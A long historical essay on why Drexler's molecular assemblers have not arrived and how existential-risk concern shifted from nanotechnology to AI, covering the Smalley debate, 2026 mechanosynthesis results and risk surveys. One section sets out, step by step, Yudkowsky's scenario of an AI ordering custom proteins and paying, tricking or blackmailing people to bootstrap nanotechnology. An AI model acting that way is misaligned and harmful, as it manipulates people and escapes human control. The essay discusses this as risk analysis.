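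He argued that superintelligence was worth getting early for much the same reason. It could advise on policy and speed up the rest of nanotechnology, shortening the period when someone could build destructive replicators but nobody had a defence. Superintelligence had dangers of its own, but he thought humanity would have to face those "at some point no matter what", and getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. He allowed one main exception. If it mattered that the first superintelligence came from an uploaded human, nanotechnology should come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

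Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 50% risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 30% risk alone but only 5% with a friendly superintelligence to help. If AI comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.50 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. The AI risk is the same in both cases, so the difference depends only on how dangerous nanotechnology is with and without that help.

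The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years allowed researchers to cut the AI risk from 50% to 30%, developing nanotechnology first would give a 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, chance of survival, and the order would hardly matter. Yudkowsky's warning about nanocomputers implies the opposite, that AI would be more dangerous after nanotechnology. Which order is safer therefore depends on whether people would use the extra time to make AI safer or only to make it easier to build.

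Bostrom gave no dates and set no target for AI. He also wanted to delay dangerous technologies. He thought that if a leading laboratory built an assembler before defences were ready, responsible nations should restrict the technology, using force against any country that refused to cooperate. Yudkowsky had ruled out delay, so his only remaining option was to accelerate AI.

### What the argument needed from the dates

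Speeding up AI to escape the dangers of nanotechnology makes sense only if those dangers are close. People building AI in a hurry have less time to make it safe, and how much of that time is worth giving up depends on when each technology would arrive.

Yudkowsky's coin flip gives an unhurried AI a 50% chance of turning out well, and he assumed that humanity dies if nanotechnology comes first. On those assumptions, if the midpoint for nanotechnology's arrival is 2012, the plan improves humanity's chances as long as a hurried AI has more than about a 14% chance of turning out well, which leaves plenty of room for carelessness. With a midpoint of 2030, the hurried AI needs at least a 43% chance. With a midpoint of 2080, the plan does harm if haste makes the AI even slightly less safe.

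The calculation also changes for anyone who thinks humanity could live with nanotechnology. Suppose someone shared Yudkowsky's view of AI but gave the world a 90% chance of surviving if assemblers came first. Even with his dates, and even if haste did not make AI less safe, hurrying to build AI would cut the chance of survival from about 82% to 63%, because humanity would more often face AI first, which is the larger danger on these assumptions.

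Yudkowsky knew that the dates were uncertain, and wrote in the introduction to the plan that it was "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both progress at a more relaxed rate. But he couldn't count on having until 2020, so he planned for the early date. This reasoning is sound when the precaution is harmless if nothing happens, but his precaution was to build AI, which he gave an even chance of ending badly.

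Nanotechnology did not arrive as early as the plan assumed, which left humanity extra time. The plan did not use up that time, because no seed AI appeared by 2010. If the plan had worked, humanity would have faced superintelligence in about 2008 to escape a danger that had still not arrived in 2026.

In the appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done the arithmetic of navigation, because estimates within a factor of ten were enough to give clear advice. He added that if the advice changed with "minor fluctuations in the model of reality", navigation was the wrong skill for the decision. That rule applies to the argument for haste. An eighteen-year error is small for a forecast of a machine nobody knew how to build, yet in the table above, moving nanotechnology's midpoint from 2012 to 2030 cuts the gain from haste by nearly three quarters.

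## Why has the technology not arrived?

In 2026, sixteen years after the date in Yudkowsky's plan, the experiments closest to the anticipated technology placed eighteen carbon atoms in a chosen pattern on a piece of silicon at four degrees above absolute zero.

People who followed the field give four explanations for why the technology has not arrived. Smalley and other critics held that an assembler was impossible, or at least a bad way to make small machines. Drexler's allies blame the US government for spending its nanotechnology money on other things. A case study by a philanthropic funder suggests that the advocates alienated the scientists they needed. The fourth explanation, that the work is very hard and slow, fits the laboratory record best. The complaint about money may still be partly right, because so few people tried to build anything that nobody knows how fast a well-funded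 effort would have gone.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. A chemical reaction affects several neighbouring atoms as well as the one being placed, and he argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. Fingers are made of atoms too, so that many would not fit around a single reaction. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger that could bond to an atom and carry it would often fail to release it.

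Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three more letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that no proposal of his had ever contained such fingers. He described an assembler that would hold a reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without help. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry that way.

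Smalley accepted the point but replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make anything that water spoils. Biology has never produced steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the reactants together, and because nothing else could touch them, most unwanted reactions would never start. If a particular push gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose a different product.

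In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He doubted that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. This was his best objection, because an experiment could test it.

His other arguments were weaker. He took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, but the design may only have been unfinished. His claim that enzymes need water was also too broad. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites work from 1984 showing that many enzymes also function in organic solvents without water, and adds that a few act on vapours with no liquid present.

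Both men's concerns went beyond chemistry. Smalley believed that talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Drexler thought that failing to develop the technology would be "unilateral disarmament". He had ended his first letter by repeating Smalley's own remark that a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who says it is impossible is probably wrong.

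### Heat, water and friction

The British physicist Richard Jones thought Drexler's rigid machines broke no physical law. But in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argued that engineers would be working against the conditions at the nanoscale, which made this approach "the least likely to deliver results".

Water strongly resists the movement of an object a few nanometres across. Water molecules also strike the object constantly, pushing it about and bending its parts. Surfaces that touch tend to stick. Drexler knew this and proposed very stiff materials to reduce these effects. Cells make use of these effects. Proteins in muscle change shape because water molecules hit them, and many cell structures assemble themselves when thermal motion shakes sticky parts together until they fit. Jones therefore favoured soft materials taken from cells or modelled on them.

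In August 2005 Jones debated two of Drexler's allies at the University of Nottingham, and a journal published the proceedings as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005). One of the allies was J. Storrs Hall, the Josh Hall who had planned a session on machine ethics for Foresight's gathering in 2000. Hall pointed out that cats and dogs have no wheels, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, has a motor and a drive shaft. Because evolution produced rotating machinery only at the smallest scale, he thought the physics there must favour it.

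That is a good reply to anyone who thinks gears and shafts are absurd at this size, but not to Jones's argument, because ATP synthase is a floppy protein that depends on random thermal motion. Hall's evidence for stiff machines came from computer simulations of bearings and gears. A questioner, Peter Feibelman, said that the formulas such simulations use for the forces between atoms were typically terrible. Hall called this "pretty true" and said he would not trust his life to his own new formulas until experiments had confirmed them.

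Jones could imagine the rigid machines working in a vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. But they would have to take in raw materials from outside, and a single stray molecule caught between moving parts could start uncontrolled reactions. David Forrest, the president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, described a rotor with pockets shaped to admit only one kind of molecule. He conceded that building such a rotor would itself require atomic precision, which nobody yet had.

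Jones repeated his objections in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. Freitas and Merkle responded in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), calling several of them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They may have been right, but well-known challenges can still take decades to solve.

### Ten months on diamond

The National Research Council committee that examined *Nanosystems* in 2006 found that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that real systems would reach, or which research path would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory.

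Philip Moriarty led the main experiment. He had published a sceptical critique of the field in 2004, and his correspondence with Freitas led him to join the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle had founded to build a molecular assembler. A British research council then gave him £1.53 million over five years to test Freitas and Merkle's designs on diamond, according to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*.

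The first task was to press a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and leave them there. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) compares this, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. The difficulty is a milder form of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In one of the collaboration's simulations, a tool containing germanium failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later simulation the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

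Moriarty's team never got far enough to find out. He told titotal that ten months of work produced only a few blurred images. The microscope scans the surface with a sharp tip, which kept losing its shape. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Clean diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had been placed on the surface.

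After about a year the team switched to silicon, which other researchers already knew was easier to handle. titotal notes that one group had moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003, the year of Drexler's open letter. Moriarty's group flipped pairs of silicon atoms by pushing them, a result reported in Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*. In January 2015, in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues asked for funds to build a single nanoparticle one atom at a time, a task they called "exceptionally challenging".

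The collaboration had planned to have many tools assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023, and nanofactories on sale by 2030. In 2023 titotal judged the diamond research "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current pace, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all.

### Carbon on silicon

The verdict on the wider field was out of date within about two years. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, had been working on mechanosynthesis with silicon in place of diamond, and Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of its papers. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, described a way around the problem of the unreliable tip:

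1. The team scatters tall molecules thinly over a silicon surface. Each stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine.
2. They bring a silicon chip with a flat, clean end down over one molecule. The molecule does the job of a sharp tip and produces an image of the chip.
3. A voltage knocks off the iodine and exposes the reactive carbon.
4. They turn the voltage off and push the chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each step they take another image to see whether anything has changed.
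5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

In the first test the molecule was supposed to pull one chosen hydrogen atom off the chip, and it did so in 27 of 28 trials. Then Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, got the molecules to leave their carbon behind. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot and pressed a carbon pair onto it. They also joined a second pair to the first to make a chain of four. They repeated each step of one small building sequence many times:

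| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These reactions took place in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or extra fingers, and the intended reaction happened about nine times in ten. Smalley was therefore wrong that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. His claim that few reactions would work this way is stronger. By mid-2026 the company could remove hydrogen, place carbon, extend a short carbon chain and remove silicon.

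Drexler was also right that the details matter. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Changing the conditions, as Drexler advised, made each outcome more reliable. Preparing a reactive spot raised the success rate for placing carbon to 93%. A redesigned molecule, with shorter legs and one germanium atom replaced by carbon, removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

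The sticky-finger problem mostly did not occur. The team calculated that the carbon's bond to the molecule was very slightly stronger than its bond to the chip, at 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139. There was no reason to expect from this that the molecule would release the carbon, but it nearly always did. This supports the 2006 committee's doubts about prediction, though in this case the result was better than the calculation suggested.

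An assembler is still a very long way off. Multiplying the four rates in the table gives about a 70% chance of finishing an eight-atom pattern without a mistake. If each placement had a 93% chance of success, a hundred in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. At two atoms per placement, Drexler's machine of 150 million atoms would need 75 million placements. For an even chance of getting every one right, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million, roughly seven million times lower than in 2026.

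As Drexler always said, a real factory could tolerate or repair some mistakes. Blue and colleagues removed a few stray silicon atoms as a first form of error correction. But each molecule works only once, and the team has to check the surface after every small movement, whereas Drexler's arm was supposed to place a million molecules a second. The carbon structures have no moving parts, and the team built them at four degrees above absolute zero, close to the conditions in which Jones had said such chemistry might work.

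Automation may help with speed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such a system could replace the person at the microscope, but someone would still have to find more reactions that work.

### DNA, proteins and molecular machines

Most progress since the 1990s has come from the soft materials that Jones preferred. Researchers can now fold DNA into boxes, spheres and flasks, a technique called DNA origami. One team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long and swung it with electric fields. The arm could move a molecule, but only with a precision of nanometres. Making a chosen bond takes a precision of about a tenth of a nanometre, which is why the Ottawa team needs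 a microscope.

Drexler's original plan began with proteins that fold predictably, which engineers could design routinely only in the 2020s, with the help of AI programs that predict and propose structures. David Baker of the University of Washington won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures. On one reading of *Engines of Creation*, the whole programme should have been finished by 2016.

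Baker's laboratory has since designed protein rings that fit around protein axles. The rings turn at random because nothing drives them. An assembler would need a motor, a way to feed in instructions and a way to make something tougher than protein, and no one has demonstrated the last of these.

Chemists have also made molecular machines without using biology, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A British group built a molecule with an arm that picks up a cargo, swings across and puts it down. It runs on changes in acidity and only moves the cargo between two fixed places, so it can't follow a list of instructions. Other teams have raced "nanocars" along surfaces at up to 300 nanometres an hour. titotal calculates that a nanocar moving at that speed would take about eight years to cross a finger.

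In the 1990s, Foresight set a test for the technology, the Feynman Grand Prize. It offers $250,000 to whoever first builds both a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and positions things to within a tenth of a nanometre, and a calculator half that width that adds two eight-bit numbers. Foresight has never announced a winner. The Munich arm is small enough but far too imprecise, while the Ottawa team relies on a laboratory microscope for its precision.

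### Where the money went

Drexler wrote in 2003 that building a nanofactory was an engineering project, and that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" would never produce one. The National Nanotechnology Initiative funded research much like this. Foresight complained in *Is the Revolution Real?* that none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference dealt with molecular nanotechnology, and that the initiative's direct funding for the subject was "nil".

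Hall offered a mild version of the funding explanation in Nottingham, saying that the main problem was too few people working on the technology. He later argued in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established researchers had captured the money. In his account, once the government put billions into "nanotechnology", people in existing fields applied the word to their own work and shut out Drexler.

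Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised GiveWell, agreed with part of this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014*, he said the early vision of molecular manufacturing had apparently inspired the Initiative. After the alarm about grey goo, it paid mainly for small extensions of existing chemistry and materials science, such as new nanoparticles. But he said the basic tools for molecular manufacturing did not yet exist in 2003. If so, a larger grant that year would have had to pay for the tools first.

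The experiments since then support both sides. Moriarty had money and still made no progress on diamond, but his team learned within a year that silicon was the better material. With money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, the Ottawa company employed enough people to put more than fifty authors on one paper, while the Nanofactory Collaboration had a single experimental team. Others had used microscopes like the Ottawa group's to move single atoms since 1990, so a large team might have got this far ten years earlier.

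One per cent of the Initiative's 2015 budget was about fifteen times what Phoenix estimated the world spent on the technology each year, so Hall's complaint that the field was underfunded is fair. That money would have let researchers start earlier on a problem that still needs a several-million-fold improvement in accuracy, but nobody can say that it would have produced a nanofactory by 2020.

### The scientists who stayed away

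Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, looked at why some new fields grow and others don't. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) grouped molecular nanotechnology with cryonics as two that had hardly grown in decades. He noticed that advocates of both had written for the general public before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. By a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, researchers who freeze cells and tissues denied cryonicists membership in their societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

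The nanotechnology half of the comparison has some support. Drexler's popular book came out six years before his technical one. Foresight's page on the debate describes chemists who disagree as an "old guard" that seems "confused and threatened", which was unlikely to persuade them. Marblestone thought many scientists avoided the field because being associated with speculation and alarm could have damaged their careers.

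Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that seeking publicity early and being rude had affected the growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and allowed that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why they grew slowly. His method can't separate these explanations, because both fields behaved this way and both faced such doubts. To separate them, he would have needed to find fields that sought publicity first and then flourished, or polite fields with doubtful science that did not flourish.

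*Engines of Creation* also brought people into the field. Smalley told Drexler that reading it in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Hostility could have delayed the technology only by reducing its funding and the number of people working on it, so it can't explain more of the delay than those two shortages do. Moriarty's case suggests that a different approach could have attracted more money and people. He came to the field as a critic, exchanged letters with Freitas about the technical details, and then ran the field's only large public experiment on diamond.

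## When and why did attention move to AI?

By about 2005, before Moriarty's team had tried to place any carbon on diamond, the Singularity Institute had come to see AI as a danger as well as a possible rescue. Most other people worried about human extinction changed their minds more slowly. Bostrom ranked nanotechnology above AI as a risk in 2002. In 2008, participants in an Oxford conference rated the two equally likely to end humanity, and in 2015 a large funder concluded that nanotechnology was not yet a significant risk.

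### Nanotechnology's place on the lists

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on its list, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom put misuse first because a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so the world would probably go through a period when someone could attack and nobody could stop them. He also thought governments would find the technology harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants.

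Bostrom meant the order as a starting point for discussion, not a firm claim. AI also appeared in a separate list of futures in which humanity's successors survive but achieve only a small fraction of what they could have. He had presented an earlier version of the paper to Foresight's supporters in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Treder and Brian Atkins for their comments and Joy for discussions. Several of his first readers had already worried for years about the risk he ranked first.

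In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held its conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. On the last morning Yudkowsky gave a talk that called AI "the wild card", the phrase he had used for nanotechnology in 1999. After coffee, Treder and Phoenix spoke about molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

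| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

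The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for both nanotechnology weapons and AI, but they thought an AI disaster was less likely and much harder to survive. Taken at face value, the medians imply that if nanotechnology weapons killed a million people, there was about a one in five chance that they would kill everyone, compared with one in two for AI.

The numbers are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating them cautiously. The participants gave nanotechnology weapons a higher chance of causing extinction than all wars combined, which makes sense only if they expected terrorists rather than armies to use them. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If people who thought assemblers were impossible skipped the question, the nanotechnology medians are too high.

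Bostrom's own view had not changed much. Bostrom (2009) still named molecular nanotechnology as a possible source of weapons far more powerful than thermonuclear bombs.

Six years later GiveWell published its review of atomically precise manufacturing, as part of the project that became the funder Open Philanthropy. The review concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". The reviewer, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, so he was not hostile to the idea. He relied mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. Scientists did not agree on whether the technology was possible. Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines of the five, and even they said it might come within a decade only with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, neither of which existed. The other three expected a longer wait, and the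 interviewees thought a close observer would see danger coming.

Funders worried about nanotechnology also had little work to support that would reduce the risk. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making nanotechnology safe, like those the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute had proposed for AI. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, but that money would have paid for building the technology and perhaps brought the danger closer.

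The case for waiting is sound as long as someone is watching the field, but hardly anyone was. Ben Snodin, a researcher who published an assessment in 2022, thought effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, had put the equivalent of at most half a full-time person into the subject over the previous five years. Snodin had a relevant doctorate and had worked on the question for the equivalent of about nine months. His "wild guess" was a 1 to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 20 to 70% chance of being possible at all, with a median arrival date of around 2110 if it was. He still wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on it within three years.

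Other lists of the period treated nanotechnology as a lesser risk or left it out. Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015) included it alongside AI. In 2020, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a table of existential risks that put the chance of a catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. It did not list nanotechnology separately. A forecasting tournament in 2022 collected separate extinction estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but none for nanotechnology. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thought the risks of nanotechnology might be significant, but considered the problem less urgent because investment in building the technology was low.

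Hardly anyone explained the change while it was happening. Some effective altruists later dated it to around 2010 and were puzzled by how little public discussion there had been. They guessed that advances in machine learning had made AI feel close while nothing similar had happened in nanotechnology, or that a few influential people had expected AI to come first and everyone else had followed them.

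### How the Institute came to fear AI

AI first appeared in this history as a proposed remedy for other threats. Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity might need to rush towards AI to cope with them, despite the threat AI itself posed. Yudkowsky applied that reasoning to nanotechnology in his plan of January 2000, and the Singularity Institute opened that July to build the AI.

At first Yudkowsky half expected friendliness to come with intelligence. In essays published in 2008, he recalled that he had started designing goals for an AI as insurance, in case there was no objective morality for a superintelligence to discover. The work convinced him that this insurance was necessary. In 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length attempt to design goals that an AI would keep while it rewrote itself. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if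 they knew more and thought faster. By the end of that year he had disowned his early optimism. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

This change was enough to undermine the case for haste, even for someone who kept all of Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology. The makers of a smarter-than-human AI would lose little by hurrying if it were kind by nature, but they could lose nearly everything if its kindness depended on years of careful design.

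The earlier calculation of the race shows how much this matters. With nanotechnology expected in 2012, AI came first 19% of the time without the plan and 67% of the time with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a carefully designed AI has a 50% chance of turning out well and a hurried one has 5%:

- Without the plan, the chance of survival is 0.19 × 0.50, or about 10%.
- With the plan, it is 0.67 × 0.05, or about 3%.

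Yudkowsky never published such a sum, but he did come to believe that safety was difficult and would not happen by default.

The institute still meant to build an AI, but its main competition had changed from the nanotechnologists to anyone who might build an AI carelessly.

Meanwhile, the case for an accidental nanotechnology catastrophe was weakening. Drexler and Phoenix had argued in 2004 that manufacturers had no reason to make free-living replicators, and Drexler told GiveWell that grey goo would require deliberate design. AI could still cause a catastrophe by accident. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Preventing such an accident is partly a technical problem, which a small institute can work on, whereas preventing a war fought with nanotechnology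 would require governments to cooperate.

This explanation fits the Singularity Institute well but can't account for everyone else. At the Oxford conference in 2008, three or four years after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, the participants still rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as AI.

### Had the forecasts failed?

The dates don't support the simplest explanation for the institute's shift to AI, which is that people stopped worrying about assemblers when they failed to arrive. Yudkowsky's curve of 2000 gave about an 11% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by the end of 2004, so its absence by then was little surprise. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was then saying that nanofactories might come by 2010 and probably would by 2015, and no one in the circle had yet been embarrassed by a missed date.

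Failed forecasts matter more for what happened later. In 2009 the Singularity Institute was about to hold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* took up the question of which technology would come first. People had debated this at Foresight's meetings for twenty years. The writer's "futurist's intuition" was that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. Yudkowsky had expected the opposite order in 2000:

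| | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2020 | 2012, then 2010 or earlier |
| Foresight, 2009 | about 2019 | about 2029 |

The predicted date for AI had hardly moved in nine years, while the date for nanotechnology had slipped by nearly two decades. These are only two people's guesses, but the second appeared on the website of the main charity promoting molecular nanotechnology, which had good reason to prefer an early date.

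Once the order reversed, anyone who shared this view had to deal with AI first, but Foresight still saw AI as the remedy. The writer compared people with powerful technology to children lost in a wood full of wolves, who might or might not be better off with guns. AI, if people built it right, could give them "an adult". Yudkowsky had hoped for something close to that in 2000, and had since spent years finding out how much depended on building it right.

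The years 2010, 2015 and 2020 passed without a molecular assembler, and each time a forecaster could move the predicted date or stop mentioning it. No experiment had proved the idea impossible either. Perhaps so few people wrote about the change because no single event forced anyone to admit it.

AI, by contrast, had visible successes. After 2012, neural networks improved quickly at recognising images and speech, and in 2016 a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around".

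### Would AI build it anyway?

Another reason for dropping nanotechnology as a separate concern is that a superhuman AI could develop it. A friendly AI can also help people defend themselves, while a hostile one would have nanotechnology among its weapons. Either way, the AI's goals decide the outcome, and separate work on nanotechnology makes little difference.

Yudkowsky's best-known version of this argument is in a chapter he wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He described how an AI with nothing but an internet connection might get hold of molecular machinery:

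1. It works out how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones that do particular jobs.
2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and post them to customers.
3. It pays, tricks or blackmails someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude machine, something like a ribosome, that follows outside instructions. These might be sounds from a speaker next to the beaker.
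5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

He thought the whole sequence might take about a week. It follows the route Drexler described in 1986, from proteins to tougher machines, but without the decades of human research.

Events since then have tested a small part of it. AI programs can now predict protein structures and help to design new proteins, but nobody has a protein machine that takes instructions and builds a better machine. This suggests that the later steps are harder than the first, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because these programs are specialised tools, far from the mind he imagined. A superhuman AI might also need experiments that take longer than a week, just as the Ottawa team needed its microscope to learn that its molecules would release their carbon.

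Snodin's estimate roughly shows how much the risk from nanotechnology depends on AI. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and a 40% chance that AI would then produce it by 2040, to get about 3%. Adding his 1 to 2% for nanotechnology without such AI gives a total of 4 to 5%, so about two thirds of the risk came through AI.

If someone puts transformative AI by 2040 at 80%, the same calculation gives a 16% chance of nanotechnology by then. The chance of it arriving without transformative AI falls below 0.5%, because few futures without transformative AI remain. On these figures, expecting AI sooner more than triples the estimated chance of nanotechnology by 2040, but weakens the case for treating it as a separate problem.

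This argument works only if AI comes first. In 2000 the circle had the reverse argument, that nanotechnology would supply the computing power for AI, so anyone who expected assemblers by 2010 could have treated AI as the by-product. The argument moved attention to AI only after the circle came to expect AI before nanotechnology.

The idea was also available long before most people acted on it. When Bostrom argued in 2002 for getting superintelligence early, he already assumed that it would speed up nanotechnology.

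Drexler eventually gave a different reason for putting nanotechnology second. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (Drexler, 2024), he argued that protein design had held up his original plan for forty years and that AI had now removed the obstacle. He expected many more steps, through several generations of materials and devices, with AI setting the pace. But he wrote that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary" and told readers they could mostly set nanotechnology aside for now, because AI would also improve robots, factories and research, with broadly similar effects.

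He claims that AI would change the world in much the same way even if it never built an assembler. This is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's one-week scenario because it doesn't depend on whether molecular nanotechnology is possible. Gubrud had made a similar point about weapons in 1997.

### Who moved and who stayed

Drexler was interested in AI before it became fashionable. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee at MIT. In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled that he and Minsky had discussed AI safety in about 1990 and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. Drexler joked that he had put it off for decades.

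In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single agent pursuing its own goals. By then he was working across the hall from Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the work as a technical report. He expected companies to develop a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of his examples was a translation program that could know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives and still do nothing except turn one text into another. He also expected AI to speed up AI research, but by giving developers more tools rather than through a single system rewriting itself.

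Drexler had made much the same argument about nanotechnology. He had replaced the free-roaming assembler with machines fixed inside a factory, and he now replaced the free-roaming mind with services that people direct. In both cases he argued that most of the benefit doesn't require the frightening version. Both arguments have the same gap, since someone could still build that version on purpose. He accepted this for AI, saying that a system trained to make as much money as possible, with open access to the internet and no checks, could produce "some nasty scenarios".

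In *About the Author*, Drexler says he is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he studies the geopolitical effects of advanced AI. He also advises two AI policy centres. His essays listed in *AI Prospects* include one from May 2025 that warns against betting the future on winning an AI arms race. He has not given up on molecular machines, and in 2024 he launched an open-source program for designing them. In *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, someone who attended the launch describes having the skills to contribute but leaning against it, and worrying that commercial nanotechnology might come sooner than people could handle.

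Others kept working on the engineering. Freitas and Merkle went on to work with the Ottawa company. James Lewis, who had written about the guidelines in 2009, also worked there, according to an obituary notice from Foresight Institute. The people who moved to AI were mostly those who had worked on risks and policy, because knowledge of arms races, regulation and forecasting carries over to another technology more easily than knowledge of how carbon bonds to silicon. Nanotechnology therefore lost many of the people who had warned about its risks.

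In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety, about ten times what Phoenix had estimated the world spent on molecular manufacturing in a year. The gift can't have caused the Singularity Institute's change of mind ten years earlier, when there was hardly any money in either subject. But it made the change harder to reverse, because a young researcher worried about extinction could now find a paid job in AI safety but not in nanotechnology.

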